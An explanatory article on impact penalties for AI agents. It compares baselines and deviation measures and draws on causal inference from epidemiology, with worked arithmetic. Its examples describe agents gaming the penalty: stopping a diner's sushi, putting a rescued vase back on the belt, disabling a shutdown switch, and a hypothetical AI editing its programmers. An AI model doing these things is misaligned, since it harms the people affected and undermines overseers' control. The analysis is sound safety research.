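# Impact penalties as estimates of counterfactuals for sequences of actions

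## What is an impact penalty, and what does it compare?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent makes the world differ from a reference state, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise its reward. Rewards describe tasks but leave out nearly everything else people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, where the quickest route goes through a vase of water. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything the robot might damage, so Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change to the environment in general.

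Real AI models also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The benchmark counts a side effect as a breach of what the user authorised, so someone has to specify what is authorised for each task. Much of the appeal of an impact penalty is that it requires only a comparison instead of this specification.

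### The agent, its reward and the penalty

A *state*, s, specifies where the robot, the box and the vase are at one moment, and whether the vase is whole. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving a square or lifting the box. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the robot receives for taking action a in state s. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that delivering the box gives a reward of 1, and that the path through the vase takes six steps while the path around it takes eight. The short path is then worth 0.941 and the long one 0.923, so a robot that maximises discounted reward will break the vase for a gain of less than 0.02.

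One action has a special standing, the *no-op* (0 or ∅), in which the agent does nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. They also wrote the penalty in the form that most later work has kept. At each time step t the agent receives

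r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much that number matters relative to the task. In the example above, the robot takes the long way round if the total penalty on the vase-breaking path is more than 0.02.

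The penalty reduces the agent's reward for causing damage but doesn't forbid it, so it can tolerate damage that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette. A rule against all irreversible acts would forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small benefit of saving time doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. Finding a suitable β is hard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

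### Three baselines

Over three steps, the robot opens a window, lifts the box and knocks over the vase, while a wall clock ticks three times by itself. How much of this counts as the robot's impact depends on the baseline.

| State | Actions that lead to it | Window | Box | Vase | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | open, lift, knock | open | in hand | broken | three ticks on |
| Starting state | none, and no time has passed | shut | on floor | whole | at the start |
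| Fixed inaction baseline | no-op, no-op, no-op | shut | on floor | whole | three ticks on |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | open, lift, no-op | open | in hand | whole | three ticks on |

The *starting state* baseline is the world as the agent found it. Methods that train an agent to stay able to return to that state use this baseline. The *fixed inaction* baseline is the state that would hold now had the agent done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues compute it by simulating an agent that takes the no-op at every step. This differs slightly from supposing that the agent was never deployed because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent can influence its surroundings merely by being there, as when a motionless robot blocks a hallway.

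The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it, largely because the fixed inaction baseline can reward an agent for *offsetting*, or undoing its own useful work. The stepwise baseline already contains the results of earlier actions, so its users usually add *inaction rollouts*, simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, to catch delayed effects.

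Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what already suits people. With the starting state as the baseline, the assumption is that the initial arrangement of things suits them. With fixed inaction, it is that the processes under way at the start suit them. The stepwise baseline allows for processes that keep readjusting to what the agent does, as other people in the room would.

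### Why the starting state invites interference

The starting state is the only row in the table whose clock reading differs from that of the actual state. A penalty based on it therefore penalizes the robot for the passage of time, and the robot can reduce the penalty by stopping the clock. This behavior, in which an agent reduces its penalty by stopping changes it did not cause, is called *interference*.

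Krakovna and colleagues isolated the behaviour in a test environment that represents a sushi restaurant as a grid. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats the dish when it arrives. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square. Pushing the dish off the belt on the way takes no more or fewer steps than leaving it alone, so the task gives the agent no reason to touch the food. A penalty based on the starting state gives it a reason to push the dish off, because the sushi was uneaten at the start.

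A line of arithmetic shows what has gone wrong. Let Y be 1 if the dish is uneaten and 0 if it is eaten. The change since the start splits into two parts:

Y now − Y at the start = (Y now − Y under inaction) + (Y under inaction − Y at the start)

The first bracket is what the agent caused, and the second is what would have happened anyway, which here equals 0 − 1 = −1. An agent that leaves the sushi alone has caused nothing, so the total is −1 and the agent is penalized. An agent that takes the sushi away has an effect of +1, so the total is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the agent has interfered. Both inaction baselines remove the second bracket, since the person eats the dish in the comparison world too.

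*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a formal test for interference incentives. The task reward is set to zero, so that only the side-effect term affects the agent's score, and a baseline policy is chosen, such as always taking the no-op. There is an incentive to interfere if any other policy scores better than the baseline policy. In a deterministic environment, both inaction baselines pass this test for any deviation measure that is never negative and is zero between identical states, because an agent that always does nothing gets a penalty of zero, the lowest possible. The starting state baseline fails wherever the agent can prevent a change that the measure registers.

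Passing does not show whether inaction is good. In the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues stress that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, and that bad outcomes of that default do not count as side effects because the agent did not cause them. They treat the baseline as a way to separate what the agent caused from what it did not, so its usefulness depends on how accurately it does this.

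### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure is the distance between two states, calculated over a chosen list of features. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this distance depends on which features are chosen. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature or as something constantly changing. Later measures compare what an agent could still do from each state.

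The simplest of these is *unreachability*. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. Designers can choose γ separately from the discount in the reward. If γ equals 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s back to the baseline state s′. The problem with this measure is that one irreversible act brings it to its maximum, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

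Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* as the remedy. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A robot in a simple example can stand on any of 20 squares and can break vases but not mend them. With two vases there are 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 states, all reachable while both vases are whole. After one vase breaks, 40 remain reachable, and after both break, 20 do. With no discounting, relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both, while unreachability gives 1 in both cases. Under relative reachability, each further vase adds half as much as the one before, because the measure counts states rather than vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which would reduce this effect.

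*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward of kind Rᵢ that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty is

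Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues divide this sum by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total that the agent could attain after a no-op, to cancel out the scale of the auxiliary rewards. They then multiply the result by a weight λ, which has the same role as β. The formula uses the stepwise baseline, since both terms start from the same state and differ in one action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the method to agents that observe only part of the state.

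Relative reachability and attainable utility are both *value-difference* measures, for which Krakovna and colleagues give the general form

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value (states to reach, or reward functions to satisfy), Vₓ(s) is how much of x the agent can get from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which differences count. Relative reachability uses the *truncated* difference, f(z) = max(z, 0), which counts only losses. Attainable utility uses the *absolute* difference, f(z) = |z|, which counts gains as well. A *signed* difference, f(z) = z, would let gains offset losses. Neither measure uses the signed difference by default, though statisticians ordinarily report effects this way.

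Turner and colleagues use a shutdown case to defend penalizing an agent for gains in what it can achieve. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, so that after a no-op it could achieve nothing. If it disables the switch, it can achieve more than that baseline. A truncated measure counts only losses, so it gives no penalty for disabling the switch, while an absolute measure penalizes the full gain. Krakovna and colleagues accept this point but note that an absolute measure also penalizes improvements that people would welcome. The choice of f seems to depend on which of these errors a designer fears more.

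A poor deviation measure can also hide the faults of a baseline. In the sushi restaurant, the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so unreachability stays at 1 and gives the agent no reason to interfere. Relative reachability and attainable utility do depend on what happens to the dish, and they led agents to take it off the belt.

### Which "nothing"?

The two inaction baselines are *counterfactuals*, which describe how things would be under a condition that did not hold, whereas the starting state is a fact about the past. Naiff and Goel (2023) conclude in *Low-impact agency* that choosing a baseline requires causal reasoning, with all the difficulties that philosophers and statisticians have found in it.

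Those difficulties were mild in the earliest detailed proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). It gave an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the penalty and μ its weight. The AI switches on only if a signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives. One version of R describes the world by a vast number of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. It compares the probability of each combination of their values given X with its probability given not-X, and takes the largest difference. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein grant that a counterfactual supposition might serve better than a conditional probability for someone interested in what X causes. If the gas blocks signals at random and affects the world in no other way, the two should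 agree, for the same reason that a coin toss makes the arms of a medical trial comparable. More important here, "had it done nothing" has only one meaning, because the AI is either on or off and there is only one moment at which it can be switched on.

When an agent acts many times, the penalty depends on the choice of baseline. Write Y(a₀, a₁, a₂) for the value of some outcome under that sequence of actions. The fixed inaction baseline compares Y(a₀, a₁, a₂) with Y(0, 0, 0), while the stepwise baseline compares it with Y(a₀, a₁, 0). Statisticians who have developed similar penalties by a different route face the same choice. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a multiple β of the *harm rate* from each outcome. The harm rate is the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for an individual than a reference action. They vary only the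 action at time t and take the current state as given, which amounts to a stepwise comparison of immediate outcomes.

When outcomes arrive later, we must also decide what to assume the robot does after the action being judged. Suppose the robot opens the window at its first step, rain is coming, and it plans to shut the window at its third step. If we assume that the robot does nothing after the first step, opening the window soaks the carpet. If we assume that it carries on with its plan, the carpet stays dry whether or not it opens the window, so opening the window does no harm.

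These two answers differ in what medical statistics calls the *estimand*, the precise quantity that a trial is meant to estimate. The review *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* distinguishes the estimand from the *estimator*, the method used to compute it, and the *estimate*, the resulting number. For an impact penalty, the simulator or the learned Q-values are part of the estimator. A more accurate simulator would bring each estimate of the damage to the carpet closer to its own estimand, but it wouldn't reduce the difference between the two estimands. The designer has to specify whether the comparison is with never acting, with skipping one action and then doing nothing, or with skipping one action and then continuing in some specified way.

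## How do epidemiologists define the effect of a sequence of treatments?

The same ambiguity arises whenever a doctor treats a patient more than once. The "effect" of HIV drugs on someone who visits a clinic every month could be the effect of taking them throughout, the effect of this month's supply alone, or the effect of starting now instead of next year. In 1986, James Robins published a general theory for distinguishing these effects. In *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, Didelez describes one of his early examples. Workers who fall ill from bad working conditions tend to leave, so those who stay longest are unusually hardy, and a naive analysis can make harmful conditions look beneficial.

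The theory applies to agents with little change. A treatment corresponds to an action, no treatment to the no-op, and the patient's changing condition to the state of the environment.

### Potential outcomes for two treatments

Suppose a patient can receive a drug on two occasions. A₀ is 1 if the patient takes it on the first occasion and 0 otherwise, and A₁ records the same for the second. The lower-case a₀ and a₁ are the values a plan prescribes, whether or not the patient followed it. As with the robot's actions, Y(a₀, a₁) is the outcome the patient would have under that sequence, which epidemiologists call a *potential outcome*. Each patient has four potential outcomes, Y(0, 0), Y(1, 0), Y(0, 1) and Y(1, 1). At most one of them is ever observed, so epidemiologists usually estimate averages over a population instead, which they write with an E.

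The most familiar contrast is "always treat" against "never treat":

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

This is the *total effect* of the sequence (1, 1), but it is only one of several comparisons that could be called the effect of the drug. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, explain that the average effect of a treatment that varies over time has no unique definition, so a researcher must name the two strategies to compare. With two treatment occasions, there are four sequences and six pairs of sequences to compare. With sixty monthly decisions, there are 2⁶⁰ sequences, about a billion billion.

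Comparing some of the less obvious pairs can answer sensible questions. Didelez gives the example of comparing Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 1), which varies the first treatment while everyone gets the second. This would show, for instance, whether exercise in early childhood still affects a teenager's health if all children exercised later.

All these plans are *static*, meaning that they fix each treatment in advance. Most real medicine is *dynamic*, because the treatment depends on how the patient is doing. A doctor might withhold HIV drugs while the patient's count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus attacks) stays high, start them when it falls, and continue them from then on. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a paper on software for such problems, also separates deterministic strategies from random ones, which give each treatment with some probability. An agent's policy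 is ordinarily a dynamic strategy, since its actions depend on the state, and "take the no-op at every step" is a static one. Comparing what an agent did with never acting therefore usually means comparing a dynamic strategy with a static one, which the theory allows.

### Treatment-confounder feedback

The contrast is harder to estimate from records of what doctors did than it is to define, because doctors often choose treatments for reasons related to how the patient will fare. A *confounder* is a condition that accounts for such a link between treatment and outcome. For example, if the sickest patients get the most drugs, the drugs will look worse than they are. Epidemiologists usually address this by comparing only patients who are equally sick.

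With repeated treatment this remedy can fail. The reason is easiest to see in a causal diagram, a drawing in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Imagine five points on a page: early treatment, viral load (the amount of HIV in the blood) at a follow-up visit, later treatment, the final CD4 count, and the patient's underlying health, which nobody has measured. The arrows run as follows:

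- from early treatment to viral load, because the drug changes it;
- from viral load to later treatment, because doctors look at it when they prescribe;
- from early treatment, viral load and later treatment to the final CD4 count;
- from underlying health to both viral load and the final CD4 count.

Viral load is a confounder for the later treatment and a consequence of the earlier one. Hernán and Robins call this common arrangement *treatment-confounder feedback*. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe it in dialysis patients who take a drug for anaemia. The drug makes them less anaemic, and their anaemia determines the next dose. The same feedback occurs whenever an agent's actions change something that its policy later responds to. For example, a robot pushes a box, sees where the box has gone, and chooses the next push accordingly.

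An analyst who uses regression to estimate the joint effect of both treatments can leave viral load out or include it, and either choice causes bias. Leaving it out confounds the estimate for the later treatment, because patients who got that treatment and patients who did not already had different viral loads. Including it removes this confounding but biases the estimate for the early treatment. One reason is that the early treatment works partly by changing viral load, and comparing patients with equal viral loads removes that part of its effect.

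The other kind of damage is *collider bias*. Viral load is a *collider* because arrows from early treatment and underlying health both point to it. Among patients with the same value of a collider, its causes become associated even if they were independent in the whole population. A patient with a high viral load at follow-up despite early treatment probably has worse underlying health than a patient with the same viral load who was not treated early. Early treatment is then associated with worse underlying health among these patients, although it did not cause it.

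Hernán and Robins isolate collider bias with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people in which treatment has no effect on anybody's outcome. The outcome is a health score, where higher is better. The intermediate condition is the CD4 count at follow-up, which early treatment improves but which has no effect on the score. People treated twice average 54.7 and people never treated average 68.0, so the crude comparison makes a useless drug look harmful by 13.3 points. Comparing people with equal CD4 counts gives a difference of −8 among those with high counts and −8 among those with low counts, so any weighted average of the two is also −8, while the true effect is 0. Since no effect of treatment runs through the CD4 count in this trial, the −8 is entirely collider bias.

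### Three assumptions and the g-formula

Robins's solution adjusts for the intermediate condition when estimating the effect of the later treatment, but still lets that condition respond to the earlier treatment as it naturally would. It requires three assumptions.

*Consistency* means that a patient who had treatments a₀ and a₁ shows the outcome Y(a₀, a₁). It fails when the name of a treatment covers several different things. Didelez uses the example of a programme that raises children's physical activity. Children outside the programme may be active anyway, so "no programme" is a poor substitute for "low activity". "Former smoker" is even less suitable as a treatment, because nobody could assign people to it without also assigning them a history of smoking.

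*Sequential exchangeability* means that at each decision, among patients with the same recorded history, those who get the treatment and those who don't would have fared equally well on average under any given plan. A trial guarantees this if it randomizes treatment at every visit, even if the probability of treatment depends on the patient's recorded condition. Outside a trial, the records must include everything that influenced the doctor and also bears on the outcome. Researchers cannot confirm this from the data. The assumption holds in the diagram above because no arrow runs from underlying health to either treatment. It would fail if doctors could sense a patient's underlying health and prescribed accordingly.

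*Positivity* means that patients with every relevant history have some chance of receiving each treatment in question. If doctors always treat patients with a high viral load, no amount of data from their clinic can show how such patients do untreated. Researchers can check positivity, unlike exchangeability, by looking for histories after which no patient received one of the treatments. For a single strategy, positivity only has to hold for histories that the strategy can lead to. Similarly, an agent's logs can't show what happens after a no-op in situations where the agent never takes it.

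Didelez also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, an assumption researchers often leave unstated. Epidemiologists call a violation of this assumption "interference". This is unrelated to the interference of an agent that stops the sushi from being eaten.

The g-formula follows in four steps. Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2016) give the derivation in a supplement to *An Introduction to G Methods*. Let Z be the intermediate condition, with possible values z, and let Σz mean a sum over those values.

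1. By exchangeability at the first decision, patients who had a₀ are representative of everyone: E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀].
2. An average over a group is the weighted average over its subgroups, so the right-hand side equals Σz E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, Z = z] · P(Z = z | A₀ = a₀).
3. By exchangeability at the second decision, patients in each subgroup who went on to have a₁ are representative of that subgroup. This allows A₁ = a₁ to join the conditions inside the expectation.
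4. By consistency, the potential outcome of these patients is the outcome they actually had, so Y can replace Y(a₀, a₁).

The result, in shorter notation, is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σz E[Y | a₀, z, a₁] · P(z | a₀)

Positivity ensures that the averages on the right-hand side exist. We can therefore calculate the right-hand side from recorded data, even though the left-hand side concerns a plan that many patients never followed. Importantly, the weight P(z | a₀) is the distribution of the intermediate condition among everyone who had the early treatment a₀, before the doctors' second decision divided them into treatment groups.

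For longer sequences the formula has one such factor for each visit, conditional on everything up to that point. Hernán and Robins suggest thinking of it as a simulation that sets the first treatment, draws the patient's next condition from its distribution given the history so far, sets the next treatment, and continues to the end. A designer with a model of the environment would compute an inaction rollout the same way, setting every action to the no-op. Exchangeability and positivity matter for a designer who has only records, but one with an accurate simulator doesn't need them, because setting the actions directly amounts to running the ideal trial.

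### A worked example

Naimi and colleagues work through an imaginary study of one million people with HIV, enough to make random error negligible. All start with an elevated viral load (more than 200 copies of the virus per millilitre). Half receive treatment at the start, and nothing about the patients influences who does. Doctors measure viral load again, decide on the later treatment, and finally record the CD4 count in cells per cubic millimetre.

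| Early treatment | Viral load at follow-up | Later treatment | Mean CD4 count | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | low | no | 87.29 | 209,271 |
| no | low | yes | 112.11 | 93,779 |
| no | elevated | no | 119.65 | 60,654 |
| no | elevated | yes | 144.84 | 136,293 |
| yes | low | no | 105.28 | 134,781 |
| yes | low | yes | 130.18 | 60,789 |
| yes | elevated | no | 137.72 | 93,903 |
| yes | elevated | yes | 162.83 | 210,527 |

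The figures are medically odd, because early treatment makes an elevated viral load more common, and people with an elevated load finish with higher CD4 counts. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, and the reader may prefer to think of the middle column as an unnamed condition.

The g-formula first needs the distribution of viral load after each early treatment. Among people without early treatment, 196,947 out of 499,997 have an elevated load at follow-up, a share of 0.394. Among those with early treatment the share is 304,430 out of 500,000, or 0.609. The rest is two weighted averages:

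E[Y(0, 0)] = 87.29 × 0.606 + 119.65 × 0.394 = 52.90 + 47.14 = 100.04

E[Y(1, 1)] = 130.18 × 0.391 + 162.83 × 0.609 = 50.90 + 99.16 = 150.06

Naimi and colleagues report these as 100 and 150, in round figures, so always treating raises the average CD4 count by 50. They know this is correct because they constructed the data.

The same table also gives the outcome of a dynamic strategy. Suppose doctors withhold the drug at first and later give it only to people whose viral load is elevated. The average outcome combines the untreated average for the low-load group with the treated average for the elevated group, weighted by each group's share of people. This gives 87.29 × 0.606 + 144.84 × 0.394, or about 110, which is 10 better than never treating.

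Ordinary regression misses the total effect from both sides. Without viral load in the model, Naimi and colleagues get 60.9. With it, they get 42.6. The error lies almost entirely in how each method weights the same eight averages, as a direct comparison of people treated twice with people never treated makes plain:

| Weights on the viral-load groups | Share elevated, always treated | Share elevated, never treated | Mean if always treated | Mean if never treated | Difference |
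|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found among people who had exactly these treatments (crude) | 0.776 | 0.225 | 155.51 | 94.56 | 60.95 |
| Those of the whole population, for both plans (adjusted) | 0.501 | 0.501 | 146.55 | 103.51 | 43.04 |
| Those that follow each early treatment (g-formula) | 0.609 | 0.394 | 150.06 | 100.04 | 50.02 |

The crude comparison exaggerates the gap in viral load between the two plans. Doctors gave the later drug to 69% of people with an elevated load and only 31% of the others, so the people who ended up with two treatments include far more elevated loads than early treatment would produce by itself. The adjusted comparison makes the opposite mistake. It gives both plans the same mix of viral loads, as though early treatment had no influence on it. (The regression gives 42.6 instead of 43.04 because it forces the two treatments to have equal effects.)

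Adjusting for viral load corrects the regression estimate for the later treatment but makes the estimate for the early treatment too low. For the later treatment, the estimate is 38.9 without viral load and 25.0 with it, and the true effect is 25. For the early treatment, the adjusted estimate is 18.0, although the true effect with no later treatment is also 25. The difference of 7 is the part associated with viral load. Early treatment raises the share of people with an elevated load by 0.215, and an elevated load is associated with a CD4 count about 32 higher, which multiplies to about 7. Some of that 7 may be an effect of early treatment through viral load, and some may be collider bias from underlying health. The two can't be separated using the table, but the g-formula gives the correct total without separating them.

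*Inverse probability weighting*, like the g-formula, gets the effect right. It gives more weight to people who were less likely to get the treatments they got. Someone with an elevated load had a 0.5 chance of no early treatment and then a 0.308 chance of no later treatment, so each of the 60,654 such people who were never treated counts as about 6.5 people. Together they count as roughly 394,000 people in a million, which matches the earlier share of 0.394. Naimi and colleagues also get 50.0 with this method. The two methods are different estimators of the same estimand, which the regressions fail to recover however much data is used.

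### Blips

Robins's *structural nested mean models* divide a total effect, such as 50, among the individual treatments by defining each one's contribution as what it adds when no treatment follows it. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe this as removing treatments one at a time, starting from the last, and call the effect removed at each step a *blip*.

Formally, the blip of treatment aₘ at time m is the average difference

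Y(a₀, …, aₘ₋₁, aₘ, 0, …, 0) − Y(a₀, …, aₘ₋₁, 0, 0, …, 0)

among people who share a given history up to and including that treatment. The two plans agree before time m, differ at time m, and prescribe nothing afterwards. A blip is zero by definition if aₘ is itself "no treatment". The word "nested" refers to the groups of people, since those who share a longer history are a subset of those who share a shorter one. For an agent, a blip compares one action with the no-op, given everything the agent has already done, on the assumption that it takes only no-ops from then on.

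With two treatments, the blips divide the total effect by adding and subtracting the same middle term:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the blip of the later treatment given that the patient had the early one, and the second is the blip of the early treatment. The same cancellation occurs in longer sequences.

In the HIV data, the later blip comes from comparing neighbouring rows of the table. Among people with early treatment it is 130.18 − 105.28 = 24.90 if their viral load is low and 162.83 − 137.72 = 25.11 if it is elevated. Averaged with weights of 0.391 and 0.609, that makes 25.03. For the early blip, the g-formula gives

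E[Y(1, 0)] = 105.28 × 0.391 + 137.72 × 0.609 = 41.16 + 83.87 = 125.03

and subtracting E[Y(0, 0)] = 100.04 leaves 24.99. The two blips of 25 add up to the total effect of 50.

*G-estimation*, the method Robins devised for these models, estimates the early blip without calculating the distribution of viral load. It first estimates the later blip among people with the same history, then subtracts it from the outcome of everyone who had the later treatment. Vansteelandt and Joffe call this subtraction "blipping down". The adjusted outcomes estimate how each group would have done if treatment had stopped after the first occasion. In the HIV data, they average about 125 for people with early treatment and about 100 for people without it, so the early blip is again 25.

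The example is simpler than most real cases because the later drug helps about equally whatever the patient's viral load. Structural nested models also allow a blip to depend on the patient's condition, and the average blip then depends on how common each condition is. Suppose the later drug added 30 for people with an elevated load and 20 for everyone else. After early treatment, with 0.609 of people elevated, its average blip would be 26.1. Without early treatment, the average would be 23.9. The sum for "always treat" uses 26.1 because the early treatment has already changed the people who receive the later one. The supplement by Naimi and colleagues derives the same rule in general form.

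The effect of early treatment also depends on what treatment follows. Early treatment raises CD4 count by 25 if no treatment follows, and by 27.1 if doctors afterwards prescribe as they actually did. The second figure is the difference in CD4 count between everyone who had early treatment and everyone who did not, ignoring both viral load and later treatment. This difference is a causal effect because nothing about the patients influenced who had early treatment. Early treatment raised the share of people who later got the drug from 46% to 54%, and those extra 8 percentage points, at 25 per person treated, account for the additional 2.

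## What does the fixed inaction baseline measure?

In the HIV example, early treatment was worth 25 or 27.1 depending on what followed it. The fixed inaction baseline avoids this ambiguity by comparing the whole sequence of actions with never acting.

Let Yₜ be an outcome at time t, such as whether a vase is whole. The penalty at that time depends on the difference

Yₜ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) − Yₜ(0, …, 0)

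This is the total effect of everything the agent has done so far.

In the value-difference measures of Krakovna and colleagues, each source of value x provides one such outcome. The choice of f affects how the total effects count toward the penalty, but not which two histories the penalty compares.

A total effect includes other people's reactions. Suppose a robot opens a window, and a colleague who feels cold gets up to close it and misses a phone call. The missed call is part of the robot's total effect, just as a change in viral load is part of the effect of early treatment. Including reactions is useful because an agent can do harm through people, but it also gives the agent a reason to control them. The reference entry *low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken no action.

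### The area between two histories

Over a whole task, the agent's penalties add up to

β · Σₜ |Yₜ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) − Yₜ(0, …, 0)|

With an absolute difference and no discounting, the sum of the penalties is β times the area between the lines for the two histories on a graph of Y against time.

For harm that builds up with time, this area is the right quantity. If a robot switches off the heating and for four hours a room is 3 degrees colder than it would have been, the area is 12 degree-hours, and eight hours of the same cold is twice as bad. Epidemiologists also use the area between the survival curves of treated and untreated patients, which is the average time alive that the treatment adds during follow-up.

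A broken vase is harder to fit into this scheme, because the vase breaks once but the difference from the baseline lasts. In a task of 20 steps, a robot that breaks a vase at time 3 is penalized 18 times, while one that breaks it at time 20 is penalized once, even though the owner loses one vase either way. A robot that has to break the vase at some point therefore gets the lowest penalty by waiting until the last step.

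Discounting limits the sum but doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a task that never ends, a lasting difference of 1 adds a total penalty of 100β, counted from the moment it begins. A designer who wants the total penalty for a broken vase to be 1 must set β to 0.01. Moving a vase aside for three steps then adds a penalty of about 0.03, if the deviation measure gives that change the same size. Because β is the penalty per unit of difference per time step, a designer can't choose it sensibly without an idea of how long the differences will last.

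Turner and colleagues object that this baseline penalises the effects of a single action multiple times. In their example, a robot that has rescued a vase keeps receiving penalties for as long as the vase remains unbroken. Their objection applies to the sum of penalties over time, since the comparison at any single time counts the rescue only once. Whether the repetition is a mistake depends on the outcome. Losing the use of a room for a month is a greater loss than losing it for a day, but a broken vase does not become more broken over time.

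### The rescued vase

The same example shows how the fixed baseline encourages offsetting. In Krakovna and colleagues' small test environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to do so and then stay put. But the vase breaks in the no-action history, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

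To illustrate the incentive, suppose that the vase breaks at time 4 if it is left untouched, and at time 6 if it is rescued and then put back on the belt. The rescue earns a single reward of 1. The task ends at time 20, and the only outcome is whether the vase is whole.

| Plan | Task reward | Time steps at which the vase differs from the baseline | Total, no discounting | Total if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
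| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off and keep it safe | 1 | 17 | 1 − 17β | 0.15 |
| Take it off, then put it back | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β | 0.90 |

For every positive weight β, the agent scores higher by putting the vase back than by keeping it safe, so no positive β produces the behaviour the designer wants. If β is above 0.5, the agent never touches the vase.

At time 10, for example, the rescue has a blip of +1, because the vase would be whole if the agent had done nothing after it. Putting the vase back has a blip of −1, because it destroys a vase that would otherwise have survived. The blips add up to 0, so an agent can have no total effect even when two of its actions each mattered a great deal.

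Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards completing a task but not its consequences, although those consequences are often the reason for wanting the task done. The penalty then counts them as side effects. One remedy is to reward every state in which the task remains done. In the example, suppose the agent earns ρ at each time step at which the vase is whole, instead of the single reward of 1. Keeping the vase safe then gives 20ρ − 17β, putting it back gives 5ρ − 2β, and leaving it alone gives 3ρ, so keeping it safe is best whenever ρ is greater than β.

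Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no distinct finished state. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Offsetting also depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent offsets only if the measure penalizes taking the vase off the belt. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, had attributed this behaviour, which she also called "overcompensation", to distance measures that treat breaking a vase and saving one as equally large changes. A truncated measure such as relative reachability can avoid the problem in the vase case, because saving a vase keeps options open. It is less effective when the task itself removes options. Suppose a robot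 earns a reward for locking a shed that would otherwise have stayed open. The locked shed is harder to enter, so a discounted reachability measure registers a loss at every step, and the robot has a reason to unlock the shed after collecting its reward.

Penalising each effect only once doesn't necessarily stop offsetting either. A commenter on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* suggested that avoiding repeated penalties could help. But consider the penalty in *All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022), whose size provably depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel present it, each step costs the discounted new deviation from the baseline minus the old one. Without discounting, the costs over T steps are

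(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_T₋₁) = d_T − d₀

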